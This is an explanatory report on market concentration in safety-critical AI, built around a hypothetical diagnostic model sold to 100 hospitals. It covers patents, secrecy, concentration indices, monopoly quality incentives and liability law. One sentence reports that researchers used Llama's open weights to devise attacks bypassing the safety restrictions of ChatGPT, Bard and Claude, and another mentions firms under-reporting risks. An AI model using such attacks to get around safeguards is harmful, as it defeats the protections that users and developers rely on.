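# Market concentration in safety-critical AI and its effect on safety standards

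## What it means for one firm to own a safety-critical AI technology

Market concentration in safety-critical AI means that one or a few firms supply an AI system on which other people's lives, health or property depend. It combines a problem engineers have long studied, systems that can kill when they fail, with one economists have long studied, markets with a single seller. The main questions are whether a firm without rivals would make its product safer or less safe than competing firms would, and what a government, a large customer or a standards body can do about it.

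Suppose a firm sells 100 hospitals access to a diagnostic model, but never gives them a copy. A hospital sends the model a patient's scan, the model returns a likely diagnosis, and a doctor relies on that diagnosis to some degree when choosing a treatment. Nobody has yet worked out whether the hospitals could switch suppliers, or what would happen to their patients if the model began to miss one kind of tumour.

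### The terms

Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* (2002) gives the usual engineering definition, under which a system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people, destroy significant property or damage the environment. Traditional examples include medical care, aircraft, nuclear power and weapons. For AI, the definition must also cover misuse, because a model that works exactly as designed can still help somebody do harm. Safety-critical AI is therefore any AI system whose failure or misuse can kill, injure or cause damage on a large scale. According to IEEE's *Safety Critical* reference page, safety-critical systems have special requirements for development and verification, and require evidence of reliability before use.

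Knight also applies the term to software that engineers use to make a safety-critical product, because an error in the tool can become an error in the product. In May 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to every holder of a power reactor licence or construction permit about two structural-analysis programs with 150 reported errors between them. The Commission did not know how the plants had used the programs in their safety analyses, so it asked the plants to check. If users cannot easily replace such a tool, it is a core technology, meaning one that other products depend on. In AI, the core technology may be a model, an architecture (the design of the network), a chip or a patented method. Economists call the supplier of such a model the upstream provider, and a firm that builds a product on it a downstream firm.

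Concentration is the degree to which one firm or a few supply a technology, and it can be high at one layer of AI and low at another. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected the market for the most capable general-purpose models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could, because training a model costs so much and running it costs so little. No single firm has ended up with that market so far. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that models from 2026 are closer to the leader in performance than models from 2025 were. Use has also spread over more developers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. Single ownership now looks likelier in chip supply, or in a specialised product like the hospital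 model.

External harm is harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller and whose losses do not reach the seller's accounts. In the hospital case the hospital buys and the firm sells; the patient with the missed tumour does neither. Some of the loss may find its way back to the firm, through a lawsuit against the hospital and then a quarrel over the contract, and only the rest is external. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, offers a mathematical model of one upstream provider and several competing downstream firms in which one can see where the loss drops out. The provider's profit is:

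*access fees − cost of running the model − spending on safety*

The provider's profit in Tsoy's model has no term for accidents. Downstream firms bear the costs, through lost reputation or regulatory penalties, and the provider is affected only indirectly, because those firms will pay more for a safer AI model. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds up profits and what consumers gain from their purchases. It deliberately does not count consumers' injuries directly, though an appendix works out a version that does. The model covers everyday errors, such as unqualified advice, but not catastrophes.

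A safety standard is a stated level of safety that a product must meet, and it can come from three places. A legislature or regulator can write it into law. A standards body such as IEEE can publish it, but it then binds only those who adopt it or whose customers or regulators insist on it. The leading firm's practice can also become a de facto standard, which no rule requires, when everyone else copies it. For example, if the diagnostic firm retests its model every six months because its engineers think that is enough, six months becomes the standard once hospitals regard it as normal.

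### Four ways to hold a technology

A firm can hold a technology through a patent, secrecy, control of a scarce input, or an interface that others have built on. An assessor needs to know which, because they differ in how much power they give the owner to refuse access and in how long that power lasts.

**Patents.** A US patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing the invention in the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, the right begins when the patent issues and normally ends 20 years after the application, so time spent on examination shortens the protected period. (If the patent office takes more than three years, the statute generally adds the excess back, day for day.) The owner does not have to license the invention or use it. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2011) quotes the US statute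 under which a refusal to license or use a patent is not misuse, so the owner can still sue infringers. He also describes a CD technology that Philips and Sony allegedly agreed not to license to outsiders. The patent went unused, except as part of a package licence for rewritable discs. The misuse rule would therefore not prevent a firm that patented a safer way of checking diagnoses from leaving it unused for most of two decades and keeping everyone else from using it. The firm could not keep the method secret, though, because a patent includes a description of the invention.

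An owner who relies on secrecy publishes nothing. Vipra and Korinek trace how AI firms became more secretive. Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design beneath today's language models, in 2017, and a year later Google released BERT, a model based on it, for anyone to use. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding even the size and architecture of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety, and Google withheld the same details of its PaLM 2. The model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model in working form, are the most important thing to guard. An owner who keeps them can refuse to let others copy, alter or inspect the model.

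The law protects a trade secret for as long as it stays secret, possibly forever. In practice rivals catch up, and the best evidence of how fast comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and alter them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that they lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months according to Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are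 catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These figures probably understate the head start because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. They also concern general-purpose models. A diagnostic model trained on records that only one firm holds could keep its lead for much longer, because a rival would need the records as well as the skill. However, a leak of the model's weights can end secrecy quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that weights cannot be recalled after deliberate release, and the same applies to a leak.

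A firm can control a technology without a patent or a secret if it controls an input that everyone needs to make it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) gives two examples from the chip industry: TSMC, which has a near monopoly in manufacturing advanced semiconductors, and ASML, which has a near-total monopoly in extreme ultraviolet lithography, an essential step in making them. Ownership of the finished chips is less concentrated but becoming more so. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

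A firm that owns an input needed for diagnostic models can refuse to sell it, serve favoured customers first, or ask for a share of the business in return, though it cannot stop others from knowing how to build the models. Riekeles and von Thun (2023), in a commentary for the European Policy Centre, describe smaller AI companies signing one-sided deals with the technology giants, or selling themselves to them, to get computing power, data and expertise. They include OpenAI's $13 billion partnership with Microsoft among these deals. The owner's control lasts until someone builds more capacity or finds an alternative, which can take years and a great deal of money. Google found an alternative by designing its own chips, which a hospital cannot do. Epoch AI estimates that, thanks to these chips, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, although it still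 depends on outside factories to make them.

**Interfaces.** An interface is the fixed form in which other software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. A hospital that has connected its record system to the firm's model, trained its staff on it and perhaps tuned it on its own patients' data would have to pay for much of that again if it switched to another model. The owner can refuse to continue the service. Vipra and Korinek warn that if many businesses depend on one model, losing access could make all of them unviable, and that a provider which starts to compete with its own customers has a motive to cut them off. An owner can also give access to some companies before others. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, while their competitors had to wait.

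This kind of control has no legal term. It lasts as long as switching suppliers costs more than staying, so it can outlast the other kinds. A firm cannot both patent an invention and keep it secret, but the diagnostic firm could patent its training method, keep its weights secret and build its interface into the systems of 100 hospitals. When the patent expires, the hospitals may notice no change, because the weights would still be secret and switching would still be expensive.

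### Would a secure owner be careful?

Some expect a firm without rivals to take more time over safety, because it would not risk losing customers to a competitor while it tested. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) describes leading AI companies as having incentives to under-evaluate and under-report risks so that they can release sooner. Vipra and Korinek add that a government can watch a few developers more easily than many, and that a responsible monopolist would be preferable to breakneck competition because society would have time to understand and regulate the technology.

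Exclusive control also makes repairs easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the host of a closed model can push a fix to every user, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users install one. If the diagnostic model starts missing tumours, its owner could correct it in all 100 hospitals on the same night. With several independent suppliers, one firm's decision to publish its model's weights can undermine another firm's safeguards. Vipra and Korinek recount that researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama model to devise attacks that also bypassed the safety restrictions on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

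Critics of single-firm ownership start with the example of a hospital that is unhappy with the model but has no alternative. If customers cannot leave, they expect the owner to neglect safety, write its own rules and answer to nobody. Riekeles and von Thun call the dominant corporations the biggest threat to safety and reject the companies' argument that exclusive control protects the public. They wrote in November 2023, during the turmoil at OpenAI and just after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit had produced an entirely voluntary agreement on safety testing and, in their view, given the largest companies a privileged position in the debate on regulation.

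Vipra and Korinek also offer arguments for this side. They write that private monopolies have often drifted towards lower quality, helped by regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firm it oversees. Monopoly profits could also fund faster development of more powerful models, which have more ways to go wrong.

The two camps may be describing different stages. *Beyond Monoliths* attributes the haste to firms' expectation that the winner will take nearly everything, so they rush partly because they hope to end up without rivals. On that reading, an owner becomes patient only after the rush that secured its position. The camps still disagree about how the owner will use its freedom. A firm that no rival is chasing can fund six more months of testing, but it can also pay the money to its shareholders or spend it on lobbying for a standard that suits it.

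Neither camp has measured how market concentration affects safety. The hopeful view relies on firms' own declarations, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic issued on safety in early 2023, and Vipra and Korinek doubt that firms will honor them when doing so reduces profits. The commentary by Riekeles and von Thun is advocacy and does not compare the safety records of dominant and smaller firms. Vipra and Korinek want the market to be open to newcomers and any firm that leads it to be regulated like a public utility.

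### What an assessor asks

General arguments will not settle the case of the 100 hospitals; somebody has to examine this firm and this model. A regulator, a large buyer or a standards body could take the questions in this order:

1. Does the firm really control the technology, or could the hospitals get an equally good diagnosis elsewhere, and how soon?
2. How much safety will the firm pay for of its own accord, when some of the patients' losses never reach its accounts?
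3. Would several rival suppliers do better or worse?
4. Who writes the safety standard: lawmakers, a standards body or the firm?
5. Who inside the firm decides when to release a new version and who gets access to it, and how far can outsiders trust those decisions?
6. Could one fault strike all 100 hospitals at once?
7. Would it help to open the technology to others, by licensing it or by publishing the weights?
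8. Should the government regulate the owner, or take the technology into public hands?
9. What can competition law do, and might it get in the way of firms that want to cooperate on safety?
10. How much of the evidence behind these answers is measurement, and how much is argument?

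## Finding out whether one firm controls the technology

For an assessor's purposes, a firm controls a technology if its customers cannot switch to an alternative in the time available. The assessor identifies the alternatives, measures how concentrated supply is at each layer beneath the product customers buy, and then judges whether a new firm could enter the market. Patents matter less than one might expect. Google owns a patent on the architecture behind most language models, yet its rivals have built an industry on that architecture.

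### What the hospitals could switch to

Competition authorities usually define a market with a thought experiment. They imagine that one firm owned every product in a proposed market, and ask whether it could profitably raise its prices by a small amount, often 5%, or make its terms slightly worse. If the change would drive away so many customers that the firm lost money, the proposed market is too narrow, and the authority adds the products those customers would leave for. For safety, the useful version of the experiment concerns quality. If the owner of the diagnostic model let it miss slightly more tumours, would enough hospitals leave to make the owner regret it? (This assumes that the hospitals would notice, which they might not.)

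Whether one firm controls the technology depends on how long hospitals have to switch. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help read scans, and needs nine months to connect a replacement, test it and train its staff. The market for next year's contract includes every model that is good enough. But if somebody discovers a dangerous fault in the current model, the hospital's only immediate alternatives are to use a model it has already tested or have doctors read the scans unaided. The same firm can face strong competition for the contract and none when a fault is found, so an assessor should define the market for both situations.

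### Counting at the right layer

Concentration is usually measured by the concentration index, or Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares. Suppose that the 100 hospitals buy from ten vendors instead of directly from the model's owner, that each vendor serves ten hospitals, and that all ten vendors build their products on the same model. Each vendor has a 10% share, so the index for vendors is 10 × 10² = 1,000. At the model layer, one firm has 100% of the market, so the index is 100² = 10,000, the highest possible value. A purchasing manager who compared only the vendors' brochures would miss this concentration.

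*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines shared by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission gives the current US thresholds. A market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and an increase of more than 100 points is significant. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it causes a significant increase and either leaves the market highly concentrated or gives the merged firm a share of more than 30%. The firms can try to rebut the presumption. Five equal firms give an index of 2,000, and six give 1,667.

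When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. If two of the ten hospital vendors merged, the index would rise by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, to 1,200, and the merged firm would have 20% of the market, so the agencies would not presume that the merger harms competition. If the model's owner bought one of the vendors, the index would not change at either layer, because the owner had no vendor business and the vendor had no model. (Other parts of the guidelines cover mergers between a supplier and its customer.) A firm that reached 10,000 by making the best model, without buying other firms, would cross no threshold, since the thresholds apply only to mergers. An assessor can still use 1,800 as a benchmark, but it is a convention, which the agencies adopted in 1982, raised in 2010 and have since gone back to.

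The index also depends on whether market share is measured by hospitals or by patients, and patients are the better unit for a question about safety. Suppose one of the ten vendors serves the ten largest hospitals, which together treat 40% of the patients, and the other nine vendors split the rest equally. The index is still 1,000 when measured by hospitals, but measured by patients it is 40² plus nine times 6.67², or 2,000, which is above the threshold.

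When market shares are hard to measure, the Department of Justice allows counting the significant competitors instead. This often makes sense in AI, because an open-weight model may earn its developer nothing and so have no share of spending, even if it is the alternative hospitals would turn to.

### Shares in the real market

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), the successor to their 2023 paper, gives market shares for several layers of the AI industry. The table adds Epoch AI's more recent count of who owns computing power and shows the lowest index that each set of shares allows.

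| Layer | Share | Date | Source | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, 98% of data-centre graphics processors | February 2024 | Korinek and Vipra, from a Wells Fargo estimate | at least 9,604 |
| Computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% between them | End of 2025 | Epoch AI | at least 1,008 |
| Models | OpenAI's models, 69% of spending; Google's, 7% | End of 2023 | Korinek and Vipra | at least 4,810 |
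| Products | ChatGPT 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% of spending | End of 2023 | Korinek and Vipra | at least 2,470 |

The bottom two rows are a real example of the hospital problem. Microsoft sold its own AI products, but they ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The index is about 2,500 when we count products and nearly double that when we count the underlying models.

Only the computing-power row is recent, and its index is the least informative. The index is calculated as if the five companies held equal amounts, and any inequality between them would raise it. It also measures ownership, whereas a vendor cares about what it can rent, and a company that uses all its chips for its own models has none to rent out.

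The chip figure depends heavily on how the market is defined. Most developers train AI on graphics processors, and Nvidia had almost all of the data-centre market for them. But Google's AI chips are not graphics processors, and outsiders can rent them through Google's cloud. A market for all AI chips would therefore be less concentrated than the table suggests. The wider definition makes much less difference in chip manufacturing, where TSMC has a near monopoly.

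Distribution sits between the models and the finished products, and consists of the channels through which a model reaches its users. Market-share figures for distribution are scarce, but the channels are easy to identify. Korinek and Vipra describe Google and Microsoft building models into office software their customers already had, and OpenAI starting to turn ChatGPT into a platform for other companies' tools. For the hospitals, the channel to check is probably the patient-record system. If its seller decides which diagnostic tools can appear on a doctor's screen, it has some control over all ten vendors.

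Market shares can also understate control when firms have ties to one another. By late 2024 Nvidia had invested in OpenAI, Mistral and several other developers, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI asked the investors in its October 2024 funding round not to back its rivals. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy". Because no firm formally disappears, the change doesn't show up in a count of firms.

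For the 100 hospitals, the assessor can skip these worldwide figures and ask each of the ten vendors which model, cloud service and chips it uses, and what it would do if it lost any of them. If the model's owner or the cloud company stopped providing its service, the hospitals would lose their AI diagnoses the same day. If a chip supplier stopped selling, the chips already in the data centre would keep working, and the damage would come later, when somebody tried to build a competing model.

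### Why the best models might end up with one owner

A high index today may not last if other firms can enter. Korinek and Vipra argue that entry is getting harder at the frontier, the level of the most capable models. They start with costs. A developer pays a fixed cost once to train a model, however many people use it, and then a small variable cost for each answer.

Suppose training a model costs $100 million, each answer costs one cent to produce, and the world wants 10 billion answers. One firm could supply them all for $200 million, or two cents each. Two firms splitting the market would each have to train a model, so together they would spend $300 million, or three cents per answer. One firm can supply any number of answers for less than two firms can, so this market is a natural monopoly. The numbers are invented, but the training cost is about right for 2023, when Vipra and Korinek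 cited an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4.

Spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, according to research that Korinek and Vipra cite. At that rate, a $100 million expense would grow to nearly $3 billion in three years. Developers must recover their training costs from what customers pay above the running costs, which limits how many developers a market can support. If that surplus is $10 billion, it can support 100 models that cost $100 million each, but only three that cost $3 billion each. The surplus may grow too, since better models are worth more to customers. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or the surplus will grow faster, and the tendency towards monopoly depends largely on which does.

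Economies of scope have the same effect. A developer can adapt one general model to edit text, check computer code and give health advice, and spread the cost of training over all these uses. A firm that wanted only to read scans would have to recover the whole cost from hospitals, unless it built on somebody else's model, as the ten vendors did.

Developers also need chips, data and skilled researchers, and the leading firms secured all three early. Researchers like to work where computing power is plentiful, so a newcomer may have to pay them extra to leave a leading laboratory. Good data is getting harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey finding that 79% of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-gathering software.

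A firm can strengthen its position through vertical integration, which means combining with its suppliers or customers. Google designs chips, trains models on them and puts the models into its own products. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it invested, then began to develop competing models. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that Microsoft could have used this position to stifle OpenAI. Integration can also help customers, because it removes a layer of profit margins and may let a firm control quality better. The main sign for an assessor to look for is a firm that supplies its own competitors.

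Network effects, which helped create the giant internet platforms, are weaker in AI. A ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else signs up, whereas a social network becomes more useful when a user's friends join. Users' conversations provide training data, but they are not the main source of improvement, and a lagging firm can catch up if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. Korinek and Vipra worry more about a feedback loop that the platforms did not have, in which a laboratory uses its better model to write code and do research, and so builds the next model faster than its rivals. If further progress does not become too difficult, its lead could keep growing.

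Vipra and Korinek expect strong competition behind the frontier. Training a model that matches last year's best costs much less, and many more engineers know how to do it. A newcomer can copy published methods or start from open weights (the section on opening the technology covers the risks of releasing them). A senior Google engineer went further in a memo leaked in May 2023, claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier protecting it from competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed only about the most capable models.

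If a model six months behind the frontier reads scans well enough, the owner of the frontier model has little control over the hospitals. Adapting an existing model to a specialised task costs far less than training one from scratch, and the data often belongs to the customer. Vipra and Korinek give the example of health care, where a hospital already has its treatment records but OpenAI would have to acquire them. If the 100 hospitals have kept the rights to their scans, they could pool them and pay somebody to build a second model. If they signed those rights over to the model's owner, entry will be much harder, whatever happens at the frontier.

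### How the forecast has fared

The 2023 paper described GPT-4 as a clear leader, but by November 2024 Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4, and called the competition fierce. On a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, OpenAI's best model had only a 55.3% chance of beating Google's and a 57.7% chance of beating fourth-placed Anthropic's. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

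By late 2026, the gap between competing models had narrowed further, and open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. The forecast of strong competition behind the frontier has held up well, but the predicted natural monopoly at the frontier has not appeared. If better models are speeding up research and leading to still better models, that feedback loop has not yet produced a visible gap among released models.

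Competition among many frontier developers does not disprove the theory, because one would expect to see it both in a market that will stay competitive and in one that is about to become a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra point out that many internet platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses, because each firm hoped to be the survivor. When the losses became too large, most of them left the market and the remaining few began to earn monopoly profits. In 2024, many observers thought that AI developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which left nothing to pay for training. Better signs of trouble would be developers giving up on frontier models, prices rising after they leave, and the leader's advantage lasting longer after each release.

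A market can be concentrated even when its developers are closely matched. Five developers with equal shares would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000, which the US antitrust agencies call highly concentrated. Developers with similar models can also have very different shares. In November 2024, the top models were nearly interchangeable, but OpenAI had a large lead in users and revenue. People tend to stay with the product they know, and hospitals that have already tested a system have more reason than most to do so.

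Chips fit the theory of concentration much better than models do. Chipmaking has enormous fixed costs, a new factory takes years to build, and nobody can download a substitute. An assessor in late 2026 will probably find several possible suppliers of a general-purpose model, but far fewer independent sources of the hardware it needs.

### Google's transformer patent

Legal ownership is a poor guide to whether one firm controls a technology, as the transformer shows. Google explained the design to a wide audience in a 2017 blog post, Google Research's *Transformer*, but also patented it. According to Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*, a list of one inventor's patents, the US patent office granted number 10,452,978, "Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks", on 22 October 2019. Google filed the application in June 2018, so the patent should last until about the middle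 of 2038. Google has kept adding related applications, such as *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2022), which names the same invention and eight inventors.

A patent covers only what its claims describe, and people disagree about how far these reach. The original transformer had an encoder, which reads the input (a French sentence, say), and a decoder, which writes the output (its English translation). GPT-style models have only a decoder, which treats the user's request and the answer as one text and keeps extending it. A commenter in *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that Google's transformer patent covers only models with both parts, and so does not cover GPT-2. The commenter is not a legal authority, and even if the argument is right, another patent may cover GPT-style models. Patent Leaderboard's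 *Issued Patents All Time* includes a separate Google patent for "decoder-only" networks, number 11,556,786, granted on 17 January 2023.

Google appears never to have sued anyone over the transformer patent. The evidence is indirect, because no public register lists lawsuits that companies decided not to bring. Cohen, a patent lawyer, writes in *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* that AI patent litigation has not yet begun in earnest but almost certainly will within a few years. It may now be starting, with plaintiffs other than Google. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas technology company sued Anthropic in November 2026 over patents on AI attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*, reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has filed three patent suits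 against cloud companies since May. Google could also have asked for royalties or traded licences with other large companies without suing, and outsiders would probably not know.

Google's *Patent Programs* describes a pledge not to assert certain patents against people who develop, distribute or use open-source software, unless they attack first. The pledge still applies if Google sells the patents. Before relying on it, a hospital vendor would need to check that it covers the transformer patents and that the vendor's own product counts as open source.

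OpenAI, by contrast, has no patents on model architectures, recipes for the main stage of training or methods of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), according to PatentVest, which analyses patent portfolios. Yet at the end of 2023 OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google, which held the patent on the underlying design, had 7%. OpenAI gained its position by being early, having access to computing power and keeping its models' details secret. Secrecy still seems to be the protection that AI companies trust most. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, from October 2026, say that companies are suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other legal protection for AI is limited.

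An assessor should still search for patents, because an owner that has tolerated infringement for years can change its mind or sell the patent to someone less tolerant. But a patent owner would have to win in court to stop the hospitals' model, while the firm that runs the model could switch it off.

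## Estimating how much safety a sole owner will pay for

Suppose the assessor concludes that the hospitals have no real alternative to the diagnostic model. Its owner will still pay for some safety, because hospitals will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. How much safety the owner pays for depends mainly on which hospitals it has to please and how much of the patients' losses a court could make it bear.

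### The buyer who sets the price

Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced the problem to the fact that prices don't show how much buyers as a whole value an improvement. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price can't charge more than its least keen customer, known as the marginal buyer, will pay unless it is willing to lose that customer. A safety improvement therefore brings in money only if it raises what the marginal buyer would pay, but society's gain depends on what the improvement is worth to all the buyers.

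This example uses the 100 hospitals, gives all sums in thousands of dollars, and assumes that serving one more hospital costs the owner nothing. Every hospital values the model at 100, so the owner charges 100 and earns 10,000. The owner's engineers then propose a safeguard, such as a second check on ambiguous scans. It adds 30 to the model's value for half the hospitals and 10 for the rest, so it is worth 2,000 to them in total. But the owner can raise the price only to 110, because half the hospitals would leave at any higher price. At 130 it would keep the other half but earn only 6,500. Charging 110 increases revenue by 1,000, so if the safeguard costs 1,500, the owner will not build it, although it is worth 2,000 to the hospitals.

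Suppose the hospitals that gain only 10 valued the model at 130 from the start, perhaps because they are short of radiologists but see few ambiguous scans. The price is still 100, since the other half will pay no more. With the safeguard, the hospitals that started at 100 value the model at 130, and the rest value it at 140. The owner can then charge everyone 130, which raises revenue by 3,000. The owner would build the safeguard even at a cost of 2,500, which is 500 more than the hospitals gain in total.

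An outsider looking only at prices and sales could not tell these two markets apart, because in both, 100 hospitals pay 100 each. Spence pointed out that a regulator would need to know how much customers value quality on average, which is hard to find out. An assessor could ask the hospitals whether they would drop the model if its price rose by 10%, and ask those that would leave how much they would pay for the safeguard. If those hospitals have plenty of specialists who catch the model's mistakes, they probably value the safeguard less than average and the owner will spend too little on it. If they are close to leaving because they distrust the model, the owner may spend too much.

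*Monopoly*, a set of lecture slides by Ellison at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the general rule. When better quality raises the cost of each unit, a monopolist improves the product until the extra cost per unit equals the extra value to the marginal buyer. A planner maximizing total gain would instead use the average extra value among all the buyers served. The two rules agree when buyers are identical. If the safeguard were worth 20 to every hospital, the price would rise by 20 and revenue by 2,000, so the owner would build it exactly when its total value exceeded its cost.

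Ellison adds that a monopolist usually serves fewer buyers than a planner would. Suppose half the hospitals value the model at 250 and the other half at 100. The owner earns the most by charging 250 and serving only the first group. If the safeguard is worth another 30 to each of those hospitals, revenue grows by 50 × 30 = 1,500. The owner will therefore pay more for safety than in the case where every hospital started at 100, but the other 50 hospitals will not have the safer model.

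In the case where every hospital starts at 100, the owner might also sell two versions, the basic model for 100 and the model with the safeguard for 130. The hospitals that gain 30 buy the safer version and the others buy the basic one. Revenue is 11,500, compared with 11,000 when every hospital gets the safeguard at 110. Once the safeguard is built, switching it on for the other 50 hospitals would cost nothing, but the owner earns more by leaving it off. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) found that a monopolist offering a range of versions almost always sells customers lower quality than they would get under competition. For a safety-critical product, an assessor should ask whether any safety feature is an optional extra.

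Fixing the price does not solve the problem. Amir, Gama and Maret (2019), in *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, found that a monopolist always provides too little quality when someone else sets its price. If a purchasing group holds the price at 100 and all the hospitals already buy, the safeguard earns the owner nothing. Their analysis also assumes that customers judge quality correctly. Hospitals may not be able to, and the owner cannot charge more for a safeguard if its customers don't believe in the benefits.

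Some safety work lets customers benefit from one another's experience, as when one hospital reports a mistake and the owner corrects the model for all of them. Weyl's *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* extends Spence's result to such cases, where a platform considers only the benefits to its marginal users, the ones closest to leaving. An owner would therefore spend too little on error reporting if the hospitals that learn most from it are the least likely to leave.

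### Patients, reputation and the courts

These sums include patients' losses only as far as hospitals care about them. Suppose the safeguard would also spare patients 1,000 in losses that hospitals do not take into account, bringing its total value to 3,000. If every hospital starts at 100, the owner still earns only 1,000 from it. If the hospitals that gain less start at 130, the owner earns 3,000, so what looked like overspending is about right, but only by coincidence. Counting external harm always increases the estimated shortfall when an owner underspends, but it can reduce the estimated excess when an owner overspends.

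Concern for its reputation can make up some of the difference. Suppose leaving out the safeguard saves the owner 1,500, and there is an even chance that the hospitals will discover the resulting fault. If 20 of them would then leave for three years, the owner would lose 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 if the fault were discovered, or 3,000 on average, so it builds the safeguard. If only five could leave, the average loss is 750 and it does not. A monopolist loses a large profit with each customer that leaves, but few may be able to leave. Its reputation also suffers only if somebody notices the fault. One missed tumour looks like a hard case, and a hospital may see the pattern only if it compares many patients' later diagnoses with the model's results.

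Legal liability can make the owner pay for harm even when its customers stay. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose strict liability applies and patients could recover the whole 1,000 from the owner. If every hospital starts at 100, the safeguard would bring in 1,000 of revenue and avoid 1,000 of damages, so the owner would build it at a cost of 1,500. But if only a quarter of the injured patients ever learned what had happened and won their cases, the safeguard would be worth only 1,250 to the owner, who would not build it.

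By 9 December 2026, European Union member states must adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability to stand-alone software and AI (Gibson Dunn, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, and a model that misses one difficult tumour is not necessarily defective. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, makers of components are liable as well as makers of finished products. That would presumably include the owner of a model that a vendor builds into its own product. Another law firm, Reed Smith, notes that companies cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract. Without that rule, hospitals with no alternative to a sole owner's model might have to accept whatever disclaimer the owner wrote.

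The directive covers harm to people but not money that an AI agent loses for a customer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, and the old rules still apply to products that were on the market before the deadline. The EU also withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of deciding who along the supply chain is responsible. Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). In the United States, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when somebody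 misuses them.

### When damages exceed what the firm owns

A court cannot collect more than a firm has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of damage the same as one that causes $30,000, because paying for either would take everything they own.

Suppose the diagnostic firm owns $20 million, and a serious failure would cause $100 million of harm. A safeguard costing $500,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of such a failure from 3% to 2%. It would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year (1% × $100 million), so it is worth its cost. Under strict liability, however, the firm can lose no more than the $20 million it owns, so the safeguard saves it an average of only $200,000 a year (1% × $20 million), and the firm will not pay for it.

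A negligence rule works better here. If courts regard the safeguard as part of proper care, a firm that has it owes nothing even when the model fails. The firm then saves its whole expected payment of 3% × $20 million = $600,000, which is more than the safeguard costs. Shavell shows more generally that a firm whose assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm may take full care under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. If its assets are small enough, it will take too little care under either rule. The court also has to know what proper care is, which may be harder with a sole owner because there is no other firm's practice to compare.

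The limit on damages also affects whether a firm takes on a dangerous activity at all. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, an AI firm might release a model it would have held back if it expected to pay for all the harm. A negligence rule does not fix this, because a firm that takes proper care does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

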